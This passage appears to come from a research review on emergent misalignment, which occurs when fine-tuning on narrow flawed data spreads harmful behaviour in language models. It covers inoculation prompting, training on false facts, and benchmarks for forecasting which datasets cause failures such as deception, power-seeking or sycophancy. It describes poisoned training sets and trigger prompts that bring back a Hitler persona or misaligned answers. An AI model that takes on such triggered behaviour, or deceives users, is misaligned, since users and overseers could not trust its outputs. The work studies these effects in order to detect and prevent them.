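The boundary can also separate prompts of the same format by theme. In another experiment, the training set consisted entirely of recipes. In one version, 20% were fish dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and 80% were safe dishes without fish. GPT-4o trained on this mix gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. When the user asked how to make a quick buck, the rate was zero for the general question and 4.3% when the question specified the maritime industry.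 The misalignment thus spread to questions that were related to the fish theme but had nothing to do with recipes.

The order of training also matters. When the team trained GPT-4o on insecure code first and then on 10,000 ordinary chats, the coding prompt brought out misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time. This was about ten times the rate without the prompt, but far below the 22% or more seen when both kinds of data were mixed. The cluster picture does not predict this, because if labels applied only within their own group, the later chats should have left the behavior on code-like prompts mostly intact. Mixed training may continually push the model to distinguish the two groups, while later training on chats alone includes no insecure code to contrast them with.

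### Asking for the flaw during training

Inoculation prompting is a way to limit spread by changing only the training prompts. Developers add an instruction that asks for the flaw, train on the flawed answers, and leave the instruction out when they use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues placed the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every insecure-code example. When tested without that prompt, the trained models gave very few misaligned answers. The educational control works similarly, except that its requests vary.

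Wichers and colleagues offer one of two explanations for why this works, in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They assume that training continues until a trait reaches the level that the examples reward. Suppose that level is 0.9 and the model starts at 0.1, so training has to add 0.8. If an instruction raises the starting level to 0.7, training has to add only 0.2, so less of the trait can carry over to prompts without the instruction. In kernel regression, the instruction would reduce the changes that the examples require, and the kernel would still determine where those changes spread.

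On this account, the instructions that bring out the flaw most strongly before training should work best, and Wichers's group found that they do. Developers can therefore compare instructions without training a model on each. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that, for datasets that cause emergent misalignment, instructions often fail to bring out either the narrow flaw or the broader misalignment, possibly because the model refuses. After trying ten rewordings, the researchers had more success with a prompt telling the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor".

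In the cluster picture, the inoculation instruction moves the training prompts into a different group without weakening the flaw. The flaw should therefore return at full strength when a user's prompt falls into that group. Several results support this. Tan and colleagues found that "You are evil", "You write insecure code" and, less predictably, "You write secure code" all brought misalignment back in the inoculated models. Dubiński and colleagues got misaligned answers from fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code.

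Dubiński's group also tried inoculation on the 90 harmless facts about Hitler, using the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler in 31% of answers when the question included the formatting request from the training data. With inoculation, seven of ten models did so in at most 1% of answers, but the rate was close to 100% when the researchers put the instruction back. The models also gave their name as Hitler at substantial rates when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters.

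The relevant neighbors therefore seem to share wording more than meaning. This fits the cluster picture if the model's activations place the two opposite instructions close together, which is plausible because they share most of their words. The team ran related experiments on the open models DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B, so researchers could measure whether the prompts that bring back misalignment are also the nearest ones. Without that measurement, any successful trigger could be called a neighbor. A different inoculation instruction, used with the Hitler data, mentioned a well-known person from the 20th century. It had a much smaller reach, and only prompts very close to it brought the persona back.

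Location and size probably both matter. In a further test, GPT-4.1 was trained to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions when instructed to do so. When Qwen3-32B had written the training answers, repeating the instruction later led GPT-4.1 to give misaligned answers to 21.6% of the standard questions. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, the rate was 11.6%, and reworded or opposite instructions had no effect. The account based on size predicts this lower rate, because a model has less to learn from answers it would have given anyway. The prompts were the same in both cases, so their location cannot explain the difference.

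### Training against what a model believes

Training answers can also affect what spreads because they conflict with what the model already knows. In *Obvious Lies*, the trivia dataset from the last experiment, the answers are false but otherwise harmless. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) extended this dataset and made similar ones for mathematics, cooking and sports. They sorted the wrong answers into five levels. An example from the lowest level is that the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid, and one from the highest is that it floats in the Gulf of Mexico. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on each level separately.

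In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the lowest level to over 60% at the highest. In all four subjects, the less the original model believed the training answers, the more misaligned it became after fine-tuning, with correlations above 0.8 on the standard questions. The questions at every level came from the same pool, so a cluster picture based on prompts alone wrongly predicts roughly the same spread at every level.

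Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the misalignment comes from an internal inconsistency. After training, the model gave wrong answers in its own words but still assigned more probability to the right answer in multiple-choice questions. On the persona account, a speaker who knowingly says something false is a liar, so training on such answers makes the model more like a liar. But a more absurd answer is also stronger evidence that the speaker does not care about the truth, so this experiment alone does not show whether the misalignment comes from the model's disbelief in the answers or from their absurdity. In OpenAI's experiments on bad advice, by contrast, subtle errors caused a little more misalignment in GPT-4o than blatant ones.

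A second experiment separates the two better by keeping the false claim fixed. The researchers chose 12 facts that the model firmly believed and created two sets of examples asserting the opposite of each. For one set, they instructed a model to assert the false claim and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described a world in which the claim was true, including its consequences. They removed these instructions before training, leaving only questions and answers.

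Bare assertions and coherent stories both taught the model to state the false claim, but the stories caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. The team used a linear readout of the activations to measure how strongly each trained model still represented the true fact. Among models trained on bare assertions, the strength of this representation had a correlation of 0.96 with misalignment, leaving out one exception, a fact about Pluto. Among models trained on coherent stories, the correlation was 0.80. With so few facts, the exact figures are uncertain, but both correlations were positive.

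Reading the data would not have revealed the difference. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any of the false-fact sets, but most examples of openly harmful medical and financial advice. In the starting model, both sets scored higher than true statements on the trait directions for dishonesty and manipulativeness, but by similar amounts, so the scores separated false statements from true ones without predicting how much misalignment each set would cause.

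A geometric forecast could in principle include the model's prior beliefs, since the same readout works on the starting model. The forecast would weight each example by how strongly its answer contradicts what the model represents as true, and the same dataset could be harmless for a model that had never learned the fact. But the two sets contain the same claims and were used to train the same starting model, so its prior belief cannot be used to tell them apart. They differed in how much of that belief survived, which the team could measure only after training.

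## Forecasts made before training and how well they score

Before publishing the insecure-code results, Betley's group ran a pre-registered survey. They gave researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans, so informed people did not expect emergent misalignment. But the survey collected surprise ratings rather than probabilities, and one surprising result is weak evidence of how good a forecaster is in general. Judging that requires many forecasts, including some for fine-tunes that turn out to be harmless, and a rule for scoring them.

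### Four ways to score a forecast

Suppose that after fine-tuning, a model's answers to four prompts will be scored for harm from 0 to 100. One forecaster predicts each score, and another gives only the probability that it will exceed 55.

| Prompt | Predicted score | Actual score | Forecast probability of exceeding 55 | Exceeded 55? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 80 | 0.9 | Yes |
| B | 30 | 50 | 0.6 | No |
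| C | 20 | 60 | 0.4 | Yes |
| D | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | No |

Rank correlation compares only the order. The first forecaster swapped B and C but got A and D right, which gives 0.8.

R² compares the forecaster's squared errors with those of a constant forecast, which predicts the average actual score, here 50, for every prompt. The forecaster's squared errors add up to 3,600 and the constant forecast's to 2,600, so R² is 1 − 3,600/2,600, or −0.38. The forecaster ranks the prompts well but predicts their scores worse than the constant forecast does. Doubling every prediction would leave the rank correlation at 0.8 and raise R² to 0.77.

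AUROC applies to yes-or-no outcomes. It is the probability that a random "yes" case got a higher forecast than a random "no" case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second forecaster ordered three of the four yes-no pairs correctly, all except C and B, which gives an AUROC of 0.75.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. Here the score is (0.01 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.01)/4, or 0.185. If the forecaster halved every probability, AUROC would stay at 0.75 but the Brier score would worsen to 0.259. A good ranking is enough for a developer choosing the safest of several datasets, but deciding whether a single dataset is safe enough requires probabilities that match how often the outcomes occur.

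All four scores assume that the outcome is well defined. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a single misalignment rate depends on the grader, the cutoff and the choice of questions, and that the rate can count a loss of ability as a change in behavior. Models with similar rates sometimes misbehaved in very different ways, and a low rate could hide a large change in one behavior. Question format also affects the outcome. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuned models were usually less aligned on plain questions than on questions that used a template or the JSON data format.

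Unintended differences in the training data can also change the outcome. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a small number of good examples seemed to repair a misaligned model almost at once, but most of that effect came from differences in response length. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning, the models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and repair. A forecaster who considered only the meaning of the answers would have had no reason to expect length to matter.

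### What a predictor has to know beforehand

Several geometric predictors use only the starting model and the training data. They include centroid distance, the tangent kernel, the projection of training answers onto trait directions, and the closeness of features to toxic ones. In principle, label propagation also needs no fine-tuned model, but its anchor strengths would probably have to come from earlier fine-tunes.

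Other predictors, such as Zhang's linear model, the Chicago team's fitted direction and OpenAI's persona features, are derived from the fine-tune they describe. None of these three has yet predicted a fine-tune's effects before it was run.

They could become forecasts if researchers fitted them on old fine-tunes and applied them to a new one. They might be much less accurate on the new one, since Zhang's team found that the most exposed questions differed between datasets. The largest test of this approach used no geometry.

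### A benchmark of over 5,000 forecasts

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception, power-seeking and sycophancy. It has more than 5,000 questions, each asking whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a given failure notably more common.

Ten of the datasets each show one failure in one subject, such as flattering answers to people with flawed business plans, or refusals of harmless history questions. GPT-5 checked that a safety reviewer would not flag the examples. Six datasets contain correct answers to questions on subjects like astronomy and law. The other 16 come from two real collections of training data. Most of these 16 have bad examples mixed in at rates of 10 to 50%.

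To measure a failure, the team wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, one of them bad. In one question, a user says it's smart to put all their savings into risky investments, and the bad option is to agree enthusiastically. A model answers each question 20 times, and its failure rate is the share of answers that choose the bad option.

Chen's group says that a failure has *emerged* if the rise in this rate passes two tests. The rise must be statistically significant when each question's results are compared before and after training. It must also exceed a floor, which is the average change in the same model's rate after training on each of the six harmless datasets, plus a multiple of the standard deviation of those changes. The group sets the multiple for each model so that harmless data rarely passes. For example, if harmless training raised the rate by 0.4 points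 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, a multiple of 3 would put the floor at 1.3 points.

The second test matters because, with 200 questions, a rise of only half a point can be significant. Even so, 15% of the failures that emerged from data other than the harmless sets involved a rise of less than one point.

The researchers fitted their forecasters on results from the 12 weaker models and tested them on the five stronger models with new datasets. This matches the situation of a developer who has results from older models and wants to forecast how a stronger one will behave. The test set has 426 forecasts, and the failure emerged in 95 of those cases (22%).

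### Language models as forecasters

The simplest approach is to describe the case to a strong language model and ask for a probability. Each model received 100 training examples, ten of the multiple-choice questions, a description of the target model and the rule for emergence. AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.65 across the 17 forecasters, so the worst did no better than chance. Models asked to predict the effect of training on themselves scored 0.448. Chen's group notes that these models were also weaker than the other forecasters, so the result may have nothing to do with self-knowledge.

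Three of the forecasters scored between 0.57 and 0.64, and their scores rose to between 0.72 and 0.76 when they were shown how weaker models had behaved after training on the same data. This is a large gain, but someone must already have trained the weaker models on the new dataset. An open model fine-tuned on past cases, with the outcomes as answers, scored 0.682.

The team's own forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.801 and a Brier score of 0.134. For comparison, answering 22% every time would give a Brier score of about 0.173. It combines four signals:

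- The *base rate* is how often this kind of failure emerged in the earlier fine-tunes.
- The *coherence* score measures how consistently the data pushes toward this failure. GPT-5 searches the dataset and writes a short report, and a second language model reads the report and some examples and gives a score from 0 to 100.
- The *breadth* score is the dataset's highest coherence score for any of the failures.
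- The *starting rate* is how often the target model picks the bad option before training.

A logistic regression turns these into a probability. With each signal measured in standard deviations from its average, the log-odds are

−1.97 + 0.96 × base rate − 0.50 × coherence + 2.40 × breadth − 0.19 × starting rate.

If every signal is average, the log-odds are −1.97 and the probability is 12%. If breadth and coherence are both one standard deviation above average, the log-odds rise to −0.07 and the probability to 48%. If the failure's base rate is also one standard deviation above average, the probability rises to 71%.

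Coherence and breadth have a correlation of 0.97, so the regression can hardly separate their effects, and the minus sign on coherence is not good evidence that pushing toward a failure makes it less likely. Removing coherence gives an AUROC of 0.802 and removing breadth gives 0.809, compared with 0.797 for all four signals fitted the same way. The forecast needs one of the two scores, and the data does not show which.

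Across datasets, breadth still correlated at 0.79 with the number of failures that emerged, and a dataset that caused any failure usually caused many. We would expect this if training strengthens a general bad character, as in the persona account, but the benchmark did not measure the models' internals.

Chen's team also gave the same four signals to GPT-5.6 Sol and let it combine them. The model ranked the cases nearly as well as the regression did, with an AUROC of 0.785, but its probabilities scored worse than answering 22% every time, with a Brier score of 0.206.

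### What the score of 0.801 covers

The 426 test forecasts come from only 27 fine-tunes on nine datasets, and six of those datasets are versions of one chat collection, UltraChat. The published margin of error, about ±0.03, is calculated as if the forecasts were independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. Across 200 other random splits of the models and datasets, AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

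The base rate alone scores 0.713, better than any language model that got no extra signals or results. But it is the same for every dataset, so it can't help anyone choose between two datasets. The scores below come from comparing only cases that share a failure, as a developer screening data would, or only cases that share a dataset.

| Information used | AUROC overall | Same failure, different cases | Same dataset, different cases |
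|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.713 | 0.500 | 0.824 |
| Base rate and starting rate | 0.736 | 0.700 | 0.841 |
| All four signals | 0.797 | 0.792 | 0.841 |

Reading a dataset helps predict whether it will cause a failure, but doesn't improve forecasts of which failures it will cause in which models.

The dataset also had the largest influence on the outcomes, explaining 33% of the variation in the fine-tunes used for fitting, compared with 19% for the model and 8% for the kind of failure. The remaining 40% comes from noise and from how particular models respond to particular datasets. Three of the four signals are identical for every target model, so this forecaster can predict very little of that 40%. A geometric predictor might predict more of it, because the same examples have a different geometry in each model. It would have to account for differences such as half-and-half financial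 advice misaligning a Qwen model but having a negligible effect on Gemma.

Choosing a bad option in a multiple-choice question is also only a proxy for behaving badly. In *Knowingly Wrong*, a model trained on absurd false answers asserted them in its own words but still favored the truth in multiple-choice questions, so the two kinds of test can give different results.

Chen's group met a similar problem when it used the forecasts to clean training data. It removed 244 of 1,000 UltraChat conversations, which the forecaster's signals had helped to identify as risky. This reduced the rise in bad multiple-choice answers in all four models it reported. Removing 244 conversations at random worked less well in two models but better in GPT-4.1. Another language model also held conversations of up to 30 turns with GPT-4.1, and a judge rated how concerning GPT-4.1's behavior was from 1 to 10. Training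 raised the rating by 0.09 with the filter and 0.13 without it, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. UltraChat contains little misbehavior, so a filter had little to remove.

### Adding the data's activations to the model

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, forecast from activations. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the starting model on the training examples and average the activations at the last token, separately for each layer.
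2. Give the starting model a test question, and at each layer add α times the average to its activations, where α is a constant.
3. Record how often the answers show the behavior in question.

The average is much like the centroid in the distance method, but here it is applied directly to the model, without changing any weights, and the result is a readable answer. In a linear model with one trained layer, adding a fixed vector would shift every prompt's output by the same amount, whereas training shifts each output according to the kernel. The method therefore replaces the effect of training with a uniform shift, and the two may differ in size.

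Most of the tests used subliminal learning, with data from teacher models that preferred pandas, New York, Ronald Reagan or the UK. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favorite.

| Hidden preference | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| New York | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |

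The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. For Reagan, the forecast was a rise of 13 points, but the actual rise was 89. The preference for New York was forecast to rise but almost vanished. In Qwen2.5-32B, the forecast for pandas was 23.2% and the actual rate was 63.4%.

Across the table's four rows, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 55 points, compared with 58 for predicting no change. So the method does not predict the size of the changes accurately, at least in these cases.

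The method's record on direction is better but harder to interpret. Wang's team also tried four datasets meant to test safety, two of everyday instructions and two of code, and all four raised the share of unsafe answers, as forecast. That makes seven correct directions out of eight in Qwen3-14B, but a rule that always predicted a rise would have got the same seven right. Unlike that rule, the method forecast no notable change on ordinary data without a hidden preference, which was right for three of the four favorites. The exception was again New York. Training on ordinary data cut that preference to 0.8%, so something other than the hidden preference caused the drop, and a forecast based on the preference was unlikely to predict it.

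The safety forecasts also correctly predicted that unsafe answers would increase after training on each of the four datasets, but they ranked the datasets poorly. Unsafe answers rose from 40.75% to 47.85% after training on secure code, which is harmless, and to 45.4% after training on insecure code. The forecasts for these two were nearly equal, at 45.05% and 44.85%. The forecasts for the two instruction datasets were higher, at 47.25% and 52.1%, although the actual rates were lower, at 41.85% and 44.85%. Over the four datasets, the rank correlation between forecast and result is −0.6. This could easily be chance with so few datasets and such small differences, but it doesn't support using the method to choose between datasets.

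For one of the instruction datasets, subtracting twice the average raised unsafe answers to 48%, about as much as adding it did. Part of that forecast may therefore reflect a general disturbance of the model. But not every disturbance raises the rate, since adding a random vector lowered it to 35.7%.

The choice of α is also a problem, because it changes the forecast. With an average from four Reagan examples, the forecast was 15.6% at α = 1, 17.6% at α = 2 and zero at α = 3, where the model began to write nonsense. Wang and colleagues say in one place that they took the best result from a range of 0 to 8, and in another that they used the largest value at which the model stayed coherent. Someone could apply the second rule before training, but if "best" in the first rule meant closest to the actual result, the numbers would not be forecasts, because choosing α would require knowing that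 result.

Forecasting was faster than fine-tuning. On one graphics processor, the panda forecast for Qwen3-14B took 449 seconds and fine-tuning took 2,519. For Gemma-3-12B, the forecast took 708 seconds and fine-tuning took 7,371. Four examples were enough to forecast that the preference for Reagan would rise, though every example in that dataset came from the biased teacher. A mixture of biased and ordinary examples would probably dilute the average.

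### Reading the text or measuring the model

A person or language model reading the training data can judge what the answers imply about whoever gave them. Centroid distance and a graph of prompts can't capture this because they don't use the answers. Reading the text also works when a model's activations are unavailable, and Chen's forecaster can predict each kind of failure separately.

A model that reads the training data cannot detect signals that are absent from the text. Wang's team gave GPT-4o examples from the biased teachers, told it that such data can carry hidden preferences, and asked it to look for signs of them, but it detected none of the four. The method of injecting activations detected three, though its estimates of their size were poor. Chen's benchmark contains no subliminal data, so the score of 0.801 on it does not apply to such cases.

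Geometry can also help predict which prompts will change, which Chen's forecaster does not predict. The benchmark averages over 200 quiz questions per failure, whereas centroid distance and subspace overlap can at least rank individual prompts. For predicting the kind of failure, the closest geometric equivalent of Chen's coherence score is the projection of the training answers onto trait directions.

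*From Data to Behavior* tested a geometric predictor and GPT-4o on the same fine-tunes, with GPT-4o reading the examples for hidden signals. This was a weak version of text-based prediction because GPT-4o had no base rates or results from other models. Two other studies compared the two approaches for filtering data. Minegishi's geometric filter did about as well as a language model that read the examples, and Reddy's gradient filter did better than such a model.

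Chen and colleagues did not run the injection method on their benchmark because, they say, it needs activations, which are unavailable for the proprietary models that make up much of their test set. Yet four of the five test models (two Qwen models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Nemotron-3 Super) are open. Only GPT-4.1 is closed, and with nine test datasets it can account for at most nine of the 27 fine-tunes. The team has released its code and data, so most of the comparison could be run now. As a substitute, the paper reports an AUROC of 0.410 for the starting rate alone, but the starting rate measures behavior, so this score doesn't show how well a method that uses activations would predict.

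They also cite concurrent work by Leon Bergen and colleagues, who use sparse autoencoders and activation readouts to predict what preference training will change. Preference training differs from ordinary fine-tuning, so those results would not settle the question for ordinary fine-tuning.

### Baselines for a geometric method

On Chen's benchmark, a geometric method would first have to beat 0.736, the score a forecast gets from base rates and starting rates without using the data. It would need more than about 0.76 to beat a forecaster that has seen results from weaker models trained on the same dataset, and more than 0.80 to beat the text reader. A method with a lower score could still be useful if it were right about different cases. To test this, one could add the geometric measure to the regression as a fifth signal and see whether the forecast improves.

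A model's alignment before fine-tuning is another baseline. Across the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code, starting alignment had a correlation of −0.60 with the change in alignment, so models that started higher tended to decline more. The relation held when they controlled for model size. Part of it may be arithmetic, because the change is the final score minus the starting one, and a starting score that is high by luck makes the decline look larger. Chen's group found the same pattern in its quiz results and considers it largely mechanical. Any geometric measure that tracks starting alignment would also correlate with the decline, without explaining anything about spread.

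A forecaster ranking prompts should compare the ranking with simpler ones based on how open-ended each prompt is, how harmful an answer to it could be, and how badly the starting model already answers it. A forecaster comparing datasets should also check the length of the training answers, because length greatly distorted the results in *An Emergent Mirage*. The comparison should include harmless datasets of the same format. Without the secure-code run, the rise in unsafe answers after Qwen3-14B was trained on insecure code would have seemed to confirm a forecast of emergent misalignment.

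The most demanding test would be to predict which models will change when the dataset and the kind of failure are held fixed. Since the text is the same for every model, reading it more carefully cannot improve the forecast, and a score above that of the starting rate would have to come from information about the models themselves.
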